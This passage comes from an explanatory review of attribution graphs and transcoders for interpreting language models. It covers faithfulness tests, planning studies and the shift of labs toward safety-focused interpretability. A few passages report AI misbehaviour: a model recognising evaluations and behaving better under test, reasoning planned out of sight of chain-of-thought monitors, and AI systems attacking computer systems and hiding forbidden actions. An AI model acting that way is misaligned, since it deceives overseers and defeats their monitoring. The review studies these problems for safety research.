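where the a's are feature activations and the u's are directions specific to that head. The key transcoder predicts k̂ in the same way, and the predicted score is q̂ · k̂ / 8, where 8 is GPT-2's usual scaling factor. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the attention patterns of all the heads in the layer. The features therefore only have to represent what affects attention, whereas a residual-stream autoencoder has to represent everything in the stream.

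About 10 to 20 features are active per token, with more in later layers, so a head has between 100 and 400 feature pairs for each pair of positions. If 100 features were active per token, it would have 10,000.

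## Testing a graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model exactly on one prompt. The two models may still respond differently to a change, so each edge is a hypothesis that researchers have to test in the original model.

Comparing outputs is not enough because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, two mechanisms that give the same outputs would count as equally faithful. Transcoders are more constrained than this suggests, since they have to predict the original model's activity at every layer. Olah notes that two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Still, his absolute-value example showed that a transcoder can differ from the original even within a single layer.

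Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as how similarly the replacement model and the original model respond to changes. To test a graph, they change a feature, run the original model again, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The original model doesn't contain the transcoder's features, so the researchers have to change and measure them indirectly. To switch off a feature with an activation of 4, for example, they subtract 4 times its decoder vector from the MLP output. To measure a later feature, they apply its encoder to the original model's residual stream.

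### Changing a feature that writes to several layers

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the experimenter must choose where to change it. Changing it at one layer tests only part of an edge, because the edge sums what the feature writes at every layer before the target. But subtracting its decoder vectors at every layer during a normal run can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a feature writes 1.0 in some direction at layer 2 and 0.5 in the same direction at layer 3, and the original model's layer 3 writes this 0.5 only because it reads the 1.0. Removing the 1.0 then removes the 0.5 as well. If the experimenter also subtracts 0.5 at layer 3, that layer's contribution becomes −0.5 instead of 0.

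Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs.
2. Choose a range of layers and calculate what each MLP output in that range would be if the feature had its new activation.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values.
4. Let the later layers respond normally, except that attention patterns stay as they were in the unchanged run.

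In the example, the feature's contribution is now 0 at both layers. But MLP layers inside the range can't respond to the change. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a feature at layer 3 may change, but fixing the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 blocks at least part of the effect. A longer range covers more of what the feature writes but also blocks more of its consequences.

The acronym prompt illustrates this trade-off. The "Analytics" features affect the answer "DAG" mostly through features at layer 13 and later. Extending the range should therefore make suppression more effective up to a point before layer 13. Beyond that point, the effect should level off and then shrink as the range covers those later features.

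Another method, iterative patching, recalculates the features at each layer in the range, so it captures indirect effects there. However, it computes these effects with the transcoder rather than the original model, and errors can build up as it repeatedly converts activity into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges because it changes less at once.

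### Why direct edges almost always pass

Suppose a graph contains a path from feature A to B, from B to C, and from C to an output token. If the edge from A to B has a weight of 2.0, switching off A will lower B's pre-activation by about 2.0, almost regardless of how the original model works. The attention patterns and MLP outputs in the range are fixed, so almost the only change that reaches B is the loss of A's output, and the edge weight already measures how much that output contributes to B's pre-activation. Ameisen and colleagues say that this effect is guaranteed if the range ends at the layer where B reads its input.

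The effect on C is a real test because B is a direction that the transcoder reads from the residual stream, and the original MLP layers may not use that direction in the same way. If they don't, B will fall as predicted but C may not change.

### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues ran a systematic version of the test on 20 prompts. They switched off every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed relative to its original activation. They compared these changes with the first feature's influence on the later one in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.72. Few pairs had high influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

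This is fairly good agreement, but a rank correlation would still be 1 if every effect were half as large as predicted. Influence has no sign, so the test also doesn't show whether the graph was right about one feature exciting or inhibiting another. And since influence includes direct edges, part of the agreement is probably automatic.

In tests that switched off each feature separately, a feature's influence on the output predicted the resulting change in the model's output probabilities better than its direct edge weights did. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to prune.

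In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov ran a similar test on image generators. For each graph, they took the 30 most influential features, switched off each one in the original model, and measured the effect on the other 29, which gave 870 pairs per graph. They point out that switching features off in the local replacement model would prove nothing, since the graph comes from that model.

| Model and type of target | Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation |
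|---|---|---|
| Language model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 20 | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 51 | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], text features | 35 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image features | 80 | 0.62 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 80 | 0.58 |

The results are not strictly comparable because the procedures differ. Individual graphs varied a lot, from 0.32 to 0.90 for FLUX.1[schnell]. The graphs were best at identifying the strongest effects. Pairs with low or moderate influence could have nearly the same predicted effect but actual effects that differed tenfold or more. So it seems reasonable to trust a graph's main paths more than its ranking of minor ones.

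Graphs may predict the effects of interventions less accurately on longer inputs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in graphs for 300 conversations. These edges are linear approximations, so even a direct edge could fail the test. Edge weights agreed substantially with the measured effects, but the agreement weakened as conversations grew from two turns to six. Completeness and replacement scores rose over the same range, so a graph can attribute less to error nodes and still be worse at predicting the effects of interventions.

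### Errors that grow with depth

Researchers can make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare all the later effects, rather than testing one pair of features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues changed the residual stream at one token position by altering an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector, or adding a random direction. They then measured how far each model's activity moved from its normal state at each later layer.

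One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two figures are consistent, because two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The disagreement grew over later layers, and the size of the predicted shift became much less reliable than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model holds normalisation denominators fixed. If a change doubles the size of the residual stream, the original model divides by a number twice as large, so the next layer's input doesn't grow. The local replacement model still divides by the old number, so the next layer's input doubles.

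Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but their predicted directions were slightly worse and their predicted sizes much worse. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not a good substitute for testing faithfulness. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar directions. Their errors were smaller one layer after the change, but then grew slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders.

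These results seem to conflict with the many interventions that worked as the graphs predicted, partly because most case studies use an easier test. They usually change a whole supernode and check whether other supernodes become more or less active, whereas the graph also predicts how much each feature should change. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

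### Strong steering and the choice of layers

Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect to change the model's answer. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activations. When they turned on a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often set it well above its usual activation.

This doesn't necessarily mean the graph is wrong. A supernode may contain only some of the features that share a role, and error nodes may carry part of the same signal. Constrained patching also misses whatever a feature writes to layers after the chosen range. A stronger intervention can compensate for these missing effects.

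But strong steering also weakens the evidence. If zeroing a feature does nothing, but reversing it at five times its normal strength changes the answer, the experiment shows that the feature's direction can affect the answer, but not that the model relied on the feature at its normal strength. Very strong steering may also put the model in a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. Researchers can address this by reporting results at several strengths and by steering unrelated features equally hard. In the experiments on state capitals described earlier, for example, random features never produced the intended swap.

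Reporting the layer range with the largest effect, as Ameisen and colleagues typically did, also makes an irrelevant feature more likely to appear to work. Suppose such a feature has a 10% chance of appearing to work in any one range. Across ten independent ranges, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real ranges overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but the reported effect will still tend to be too large.

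In the acronym study, this selection most directly inflates the effect on the output, so the changes in intermediate features are somewhat better evidence. The test on 20 prompts avoids the problem because, for every feature, the range covered the feature's own layer and the next two.

*DifFRACT* adds safeguards that the language-model case studies mostly lack. For ten experiments, people judged pairs of images without knowing which intervention had produced them. In one comparison, the researchers tried to stop the generator from giving an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from a graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen for being active together with the target. This is good evidence that the graph contained useful information that a list of active features would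 not.

### Testing for a missing step

A graph can correctly predict the effect of an intervention and still leave out a step. If A activates B and B activates C, a graph with a single edge from A to C omits B but still correctly predicts that switching off A will weaken C. Cross-layer transcoders are prone to this omission, as the network that computes two XORs showed.

Lange and colleagues propose a more specific test, which blocks what one layer passes to the next without removing either layer. If both layers just add to the same feature, the feature should remain. If the later layer transforms the earlier one's result, the behaviour should fail. In their small network, blocking this signal stopped the network from producing the answer, so the cross-layer transcoder's one-step account was wrong.

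The cut was easy because each value in that network has its own dimension in the residual stream. In a language model, features share dimensions, so blocking one signal tends to disturb others. An easier warning sign to check for is a layer that has no active features in the graph even though its neurons clearly matter to the output.

### Features that stayed off

Even a graph that passes all these tests includes only active features, but a model sometimes gives an answer because one feature kept another from activating. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are an important part of the explanation, but they don't appear in the graph.

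For example, feature A keeps feature D switched off in the earlier toy network. Suppose D receives 3.0 from a token and has a connection of strength −0.6 from A. When A's activation is 4, D's pre-activation is 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6, below its threshold of 1. If an experimenter halves A's activation to 2, D's pre-activation rises to 1.8, so D switches on and adds 3.6 to the output through a connection of strength 2.0.

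The calculation for D also shows how to explain why a feature is inactive. A pre-activation is a sum of contributions whether or not the feature is active, so a researcher can compute the edges into D as usual. These edges would show that the token raised D's pre-activation and A lowered it. *DifFRACT* builds its graphs around pre-activations partly for this reason.

D is hard to find among tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found such features in Haiku by comparing prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether they mentioned Michael Jordan or an invented person called Michael Batkin. Features active on only one of the two prompts may have been suppressed on the other. This works well when a researcher already suspects what the model might have done instead, but attribution graphs are useful partly because they can reveal mechanisms nobody has thought of.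 Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for inactive features that switch on when a single active feature is removed.

An attribution graph explains why a model produced its output, but not why it didn't produce a different one. Lindsey and colleagues still list this as an open problem in the August 2025 replication. The missing explanation may be the most important part for a safety researcher who wants to know why a model did not refuse a harmful request.

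### Is an attribution graph a computational graph?

Another objection applies even to a graph that includes every relevant feature. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that a full explanation of a network should be a computational graph, an algorithm that someone could run from input to output. They say an attribution graph falls short because nobody can compute the model's output from it alone. It records how strongly one node influenced another on one input, but not the function that connects them. For example, an edge with a weight of 2.0 doesn't show what would happen if the source node became twice as active. They make the same criticism of their own graphs, which they build from pieces of a model's weights.

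One reply is that a transcoder graph comes from a local replacement model that researchers can run. Each feature in that model multiplies its inputs by fixed connection strengths, adds the results and a bias, and applies a threshold. These functions are known from the method, although the drawing of the graph omits them.

The toy network, now including D, shows how much depends on them. Its output was 4.0 when A had an activation of 4. Here are three predictions for what happens when A falls to 2:

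| Information used | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Edges only | 2.0 |
| Edges and C's threshold | 0.5 |
| Whole local replacement model, including D | 4.1 |

The first two predictions come from the earlier example. In the whole local replacement model, D switches on and more than makes up for the loss of C. Bushnaq and colleagues are therefore right about the graph itself. The edges into the output add up to the original 4.0, but this only sums numbers already recorded during the original run.

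The local replacement model is a computational graph in that sense, at least for one prompt. But it uses attention patterns, normalisation denominators and error terms from running the original model on that prompt, so each new prompt requires another run of the original. The ordinary replacement model can process any prompt without these values, but its predictions often differ from the original model's.

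A replacement model can run without being faithful to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues note that transcoders have far wider layers than the MLP layers they replace, and often different nonlinear functions, so they can perform computations that the original architecture could not represent. Running the local replacement model shows exactly how the transcoder's version of the computation works, but testing whether the original works the same way still requires interventions. The errors that build up over later layers suggest that the match is often only approximate.

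Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this mismatch by splitting the original model's weights into pieces, so every combination of the pieces is a possible setting of the original network. They train the pieces to withstand ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. But they haven't yet worked out how the pieces interact at the MLP layers' nonlinear functions, so they don't have a full computational graph either. They still think attribution graphs are useful as a basic picture of how information flows.

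To find out which features led to one answer, a researcher may need only a graph and some well-chosen interventions. Predicting what the model will do on other inputs also requires understanding the functions it computes. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

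## What graphs of single prompts have shown

A graph of a single run can reveal steps that the model's output doesn't show. The best-known examples come from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, which they say capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present these examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as evidence of how common those mechanisms are.

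### Three mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or by recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote the name of a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps here, although it also uses a shortcut.

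Interventions supported this account. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote a capital made Haiku output something other than a capital.

The most convincing test, which other researchers later repeated on Gemma-2, was to replace the Texas features with California ones. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of a specific other state. Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

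In another case study, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced "rabbit" back through the graph, they found important features at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn fed features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. They had expected Haiku to improvise, reaching the end of the line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

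To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder had not learned features for some of the planned words.

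The "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, mentioned earlier, also come from this work. The graphs suggest that these features are active by default when a user asks a question, which is why Haiku declines to say what sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names on the Batkin prompt, Haiku claimed that he played chess. This suggests that a model could give a false answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features but the model doesn't know the fact in question.

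### Planning in smaller and larger models

Finding a plan in one commercial model doesn't show how large a model must be to plan. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. By their definition, a model plans only if it internally represents a future word and that representation causes it both to write the word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

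This is stricter than the test in many earlier studies, which checked only whether researchers could predict a future word from the model's activity. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its activity may well reveal its later outputs, but it doesn't need a plan to produce them.

The main task gave five models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". The main problem does not seem to be that models don't know the later word, since on a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs were left but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

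In a typical graph for the largest model, features for "accountant" activate features that promote the start of that word, which in turn activate features that promote "an". To test this pattern on many prompts, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

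Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an" on prompts where they had succeeded. Multiplying them by five on prompts where the models had failed made "an" much more likely. The second result is stronger evidence, because zeroing random features also occasionally hurt performance, but boosting random features never helped. Neither change made much difference on prompts that required "a", perhaps because models choose the more common article anyway.

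Hanna and Ameisen tested whether an "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly by holding all other features fixed while they changed the planning features. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped, so the features in between seem to matter. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but they find this explanation much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where models also choose "is" correctly.

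The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had planning features too. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer of these features were active than when they correctly chose "an". The ability to plan therefore seems to develop gradually with model size.

Choosing an article requires looking only one word beyond it. To test longer planning, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models completed the couplets with a rhyme more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. When steered towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, the models did some planning, and larger models did more. The evidence for planning a whole line still comes mainly from Haiku.

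The question matters for safety because developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. A model that can plan without writing anything down could pursue a harmful goal without alerting them.

### Detecting wrong reasoning steps

All of these findings required someone to read and label graphs. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether a classifier could detect errors from a graph's statistics alone. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders, had the model solve problems step by step, and made a pruned graph for each step.

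The classifier received a list of numbers for each graph, including the number of active features, how active and influential they were, and how densely the nodes were connected. From these, it classified each step as right or wrong. The problems were logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

The table compares the classifier's scores with those of the best alternative for each task. A score is the probability that a method ranks a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the share of correct steps that the classifier would flag if it had to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

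| Task | Best alternative | Graph classifier | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37% |
| Word problems | 62.6% | 70.2% | 80% |

The classifier did better than every alternative on all three tasks, but it would raise far too many false alarms to be useful by itself. On the logical expressions, only about 2 in 1,000 steps were wrong, and to catch nearly all of them the classifier would have to flag about 790 correct steps in every 1,000. Zhao and colleagues also say the method needs too much computation to be a practical checker, and present it as a scientific instrument.

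The classifier transferred poorly from one task to another. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0% on word problems, below the best alternative. After training on logical expressions, it scored 44.4%, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together mostly solved this, with scores of 90.5% on arithmetic and 70.6% on word problems, although the score on logical expressions fell to 65.2%. These graphs don't seem to contain one general sign of faulty reasoning, so a developer would need labelled examples of each kind of error.

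It is also unclear how much the connections in the graph contributed. Leaving out statistics about the graph's shape lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out the features' activations and influence lowered it to 88.3%. The alternatives used output probabilities or the model's raw activity, so a fairer test would compare the graph-based classifier with one that sees only which transcoder features are active.

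In one case, Zhao and colleagues used a flagged step to correct the model. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), it computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 when it should have added 7 first. The graph contained an unusually active feature related to multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set it to zero, the model added 7 to get 21 and then reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough. Two examples are too few to show how often such repairs would work. Both were also made in a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, and this version may make different mistakes from the original.

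### What reasoning training changed

Hu and colleagues' graph for the word "Wait", described earlier, led to a more general result. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of the same model trained to reason at length. Their transcoder adapters had 229,000 features in total, each representing part of the difference between the two models' MLP layers.

A language model sorted these features into categories. Only about 9% seemed related to the distinctive behaviour of reasoning models, such as hesitating or revisiting an assumption. About 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science and code, and 48% looked like features that any language model would have.

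In the graph for "Wait", the word depended mainly on two groups of adapter features. One group promoted hesitation words, and the other responded only to formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hu and colleagues searched the whole adapter for features like these and found 5,623, or about 2.5% of the total.

Removing both groups of features cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition mathematics problems. Adding only these features to a version of the model without the other changes to its MLP layers fully restored the frequency of "wait" and about three quarters of the response length. Adding either group alone had little effect.

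Suppressing the same features in the real reasoning model also shortened its responses, although accuracy suffered somewhat more. This is one of the better examples of a graph leading to something useful, because a hypothesis from a few prompts held up across benchmarks. Without the graph, researchers could easily have missed the formatting features, which are less obvious candidates than features that promote "wait". A graph also helped researchers choose what to change in the colour experiments on image generators described earlier. Changes to the attention layers remain unexplained.

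### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

These results are interesting, but few have solved a practical problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now chooses problems whose solutions could help advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on specific tasks.

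One reason is disappointment with the progress of the more ambitious work, both its own and other people's. Another is that models now show behaviour that safety researchers want to understand directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them. Most existing methods work poorly on this behaviour because it involves large models, complex environments, long written reasoning and many actions in a row.

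Google DeepMind also lists technical obstacles. Features overlap within and across layers, and learned features leave errors that show "no signs of going away". Models compensate for ablations, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.

The team illustrates its new approach with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

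Google DeepMind considers reverse-engineering worth pursuing as one bet among several, and wants researchers to judge it by what it achieves on real tasks, not by how accurately a set of features reconstructs a model's activity. It counts the discovery of planning among the field's successes. In its view, sparse autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for, but once a researcher has a clear question, building a dataset for it works better.

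The same is probably true of attribution graphs. Researchers had expected the model to improvise and were surprised to find it planning at the line break. But none of the studies above compares a graph with a simpler method on a safety problem. Anthropic's study of harmful intent in multiple-choice questions came closest to a safety problem, but it used short artificial questions.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons:

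- Safety teams already need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.
- Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring a model's internal activity is therefore more urgent.
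- Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the context led to its decision.

Lindsey says the team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, but some of the newer work describes this at levels of abstraction other than components and their connections. Circuits may still be useful in investigations, since an attribution graph is meant to show what in a prompt led to a particular output. But each graph starts from a single token, while an incident may span many thousands of tokens and actions.

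### The case for continuing

Some critics think judging research by near-term results will prevent important discoveries. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed, let alone planned for them to be useful within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI. A third pointed out that much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about also came from curiosity. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thought the field's disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable.

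*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects more specifically that the pragmatic approach compares methods that look inside a model with methods that don't, even though looking inside takes extra work. The research that survives is then the research that wins this comparison, which may not produce the most understanding. The post argues that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving the measured result. This is a fair warning about choosing tasks badly, but Google DeepMind allows tasks that test understanding, such as predicting what an intervention will do or finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

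In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes how difficult reverse-engineering is. Cammarata helped describe the neuron for cat faces and car fronts in InceptionV1, and now thinks the researchers misread such evidence. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer seemed interpretable, but with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them are easy to interpret. Cammarata also reports that he can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

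The essay calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could trace computations through a model's own neurons and avoid the errors that transcoders introduce. They would still have to explain behaviour that spans long reasoning and many actions.

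## Why one simple account of many inputs is wanted

Most of the findings in the previous section began with a graph of one prompt, which records a single run of the model. In the August 2025 replication, Lindsey and colleagues note that general algorithms often become apparent only when researchers study many related prompts together. In their example, addition, earlier research found evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show features that each cover particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table.

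Researchers would like graphs whose nodes and edges recur from prompt to prompt, mainly because such graphs could help predict how a model will behave on new prompts. Safety testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts that users will send, so an explanation is much more useful if it also covers untested ones.

Graphs that shared most of their features would also take less work to read, because researchers could reuse the labels. If every new graph contained mostly new features, annotating a thousand graphs would take about a thousand times as long as annotating one.

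Recurrence also makes false explanations easier to catch. Many explanations can fit one prompt, and each additional prompt can show that one of them is wrong. The mislabelled addition feature described earlier is an example.

### A separate part for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a model's weights into components, use an extreme case to show that an account can fit every input and still explain nothing. In it, each text in the training data has its own component, which makes the model produce its original output on that text and is marked as needed only there. One more component, never marked as needed, makes all the components sum to the original weights.

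A lookup table with one entry for each training text reproduces every output in the training data. It also looks as sparse as possible, because it uses only one component per text. But someone could build it without looking inside the model, and it predicts nothing about a new text.

To rule out such accounts, Bushnaq and colleagues require that explanations of single inputs can be joined. Let S₁ be the set of components needed on input x₁, and S₂ the set needed on input x₂. If f(x | S) is the output on x when the model runs with only the components in S, then

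f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂ together),

f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ and S₂ together).

In other words, the parts used on one input must not spoil the output on the other.

Suppose a model has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input. A lookup table for the inputs 3 and 5 has one component for each input, both with a weight of 2, and a leftover component of −2 so that the weights sum to 2. Each input's component gives the correct answer on that input, 6 or 10. But the two input components together have a weight of 4 and give 12 and 20, so the table fails. An account that uses one component of weight 2 for both inputs passes.

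If the condition holds, researchers can combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of a narrow task, such as closing brackets, and then combine explanations of narrow tasks into explanations of broader ones. Bushnaq and colleagues enforce the condition by training the components so that researchers can remove the unneeded ones in any combination.

They don't know how strict the condition should be. Unneeded components usually have small effects, but someone who looked hard enough could find a combination whose effects add up and change the output. A very strict test would therefore reject accounts that seem right. They suggest requiring an account to withstand the ablations researchers are likely to perform.

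Transcoders can meet a condition like this too easily. A feature that detects one particular text stays off on all others, so it can't make their outputs wrong. A transcoder could therefore meet the condition and still be a lookup table. Ruling that out requires some limit on the total number of parts.

### Sparse on each prompt, complicated overall

Suppose two dictionaries of features reproduce a model's behaviour equally well. The large one has 500 features, of which 5 are active on each prompt. The small one has 20 features, of which 8 are active. Picking out one item from a list of n takes log₂ n bits, so the two compare as follows:

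| | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per prompt | 5 | 8 |
| Bits to name them | 5 × log₂ 500 ≈ 45 | 8 × log₂ 20 ≈ 35 |
| Features to explain in total | 500 | 20 |
| Pairs that could be connected | 124,750 | 190 |

A graph made with the large dictionary has fewer nodes, so anyone who looked at one prompt would prefer it. By every other measure in the table, the small dictionary is simpler. (If the order of the active features doesn't matter, naming them takes about 38 and 17 bits, which widens the gap.)

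Including the bits needed to explain the features makes the difference larger. Suppose explaining one feature takes 1,000 bits. Explaining every feature and then naming the active ones on 1,000 prompts would take 545,000 bits with the large dictionary and 55,000 with the small one.

This comparison assumes that the features in both dictionaries are equally easy to understand. A model's own neurons usually form a smaller dictionary than a transcoder's features, but each neuron can have several unrelated meanings, and the longer explanations this requires can cancel the benefit of having fewer entries.

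Training a transcoder tends to favour large dictionaries, because the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at a time, not how many exist. This can lead to feature splitting, where a larger transcoder replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. Researchers at Anthropic wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the transcoder grew.

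A related problem is feature absorption, where a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature would otherwise cover. For example, a general feature for US cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles. A researcher who compared graphs for prompts about Chicago and New York could then wrongly conclude that the model handles the two cities differently.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting in a language model with 67 million parameters. When they increased the size of their transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion. With their own method, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when they made eight times as many available. They also checked the directions of the transcoder features and concluded that most of the growth came from splitting rather than new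 discoveries.

Splitting a feature into narrower ones makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism, because the same step can involve different features in each graph. Still, each "during" feature may reflect a real difference in context, and a smaller transcoder would capture less of the computation.

### Which description should be short?

A preference for simple accounts is only useful if researchers can say what should be simple. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three things that a method could try to describe briefly:

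- **Activations.** Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a model's activity by listing which features are active and how strongly.
- **Parameters.** Their own method describes the weights that matter on each input by listing which components the model needs and what those components contain.
- **The computation.** This is the series of steps that turns an input into an output, and it is what researchers ultimately want to understand.

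The simplest account of a behaviour across all inputs may not be the simplest account of each input. For example, a lookup table for the last digit of a sum needs 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, but only one entry is active at a time. A model could also place each digit d on a circle at 36 × d degrees and add the angles. For 7 + 8, this gives 252 + 288 = 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The circle method replaces the 100 entries with one rule, but every sum uses the whole rule.

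The table therefore uses fewer active features, but the circle gives a shorter algorithm. This may be why attribution graphs of addition show lookup-table features where other methods found a helix. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because training them preserves information but not geometry.

There is no agreed way to measure the length of a computation. The length depends on which operations count as a single step. The circle method is short if adding two angles is one step, but the table may be the shortest account if every step has to have the form "if these inputs, then this output". Any measure also has to trade length against accuracy, since leaving out a component that matters slightly makes the description shorter but a little less accurate. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they penalise only a stand-in for computational simplicity,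 and that a general measure remains an open problem.

### Averaging over a task

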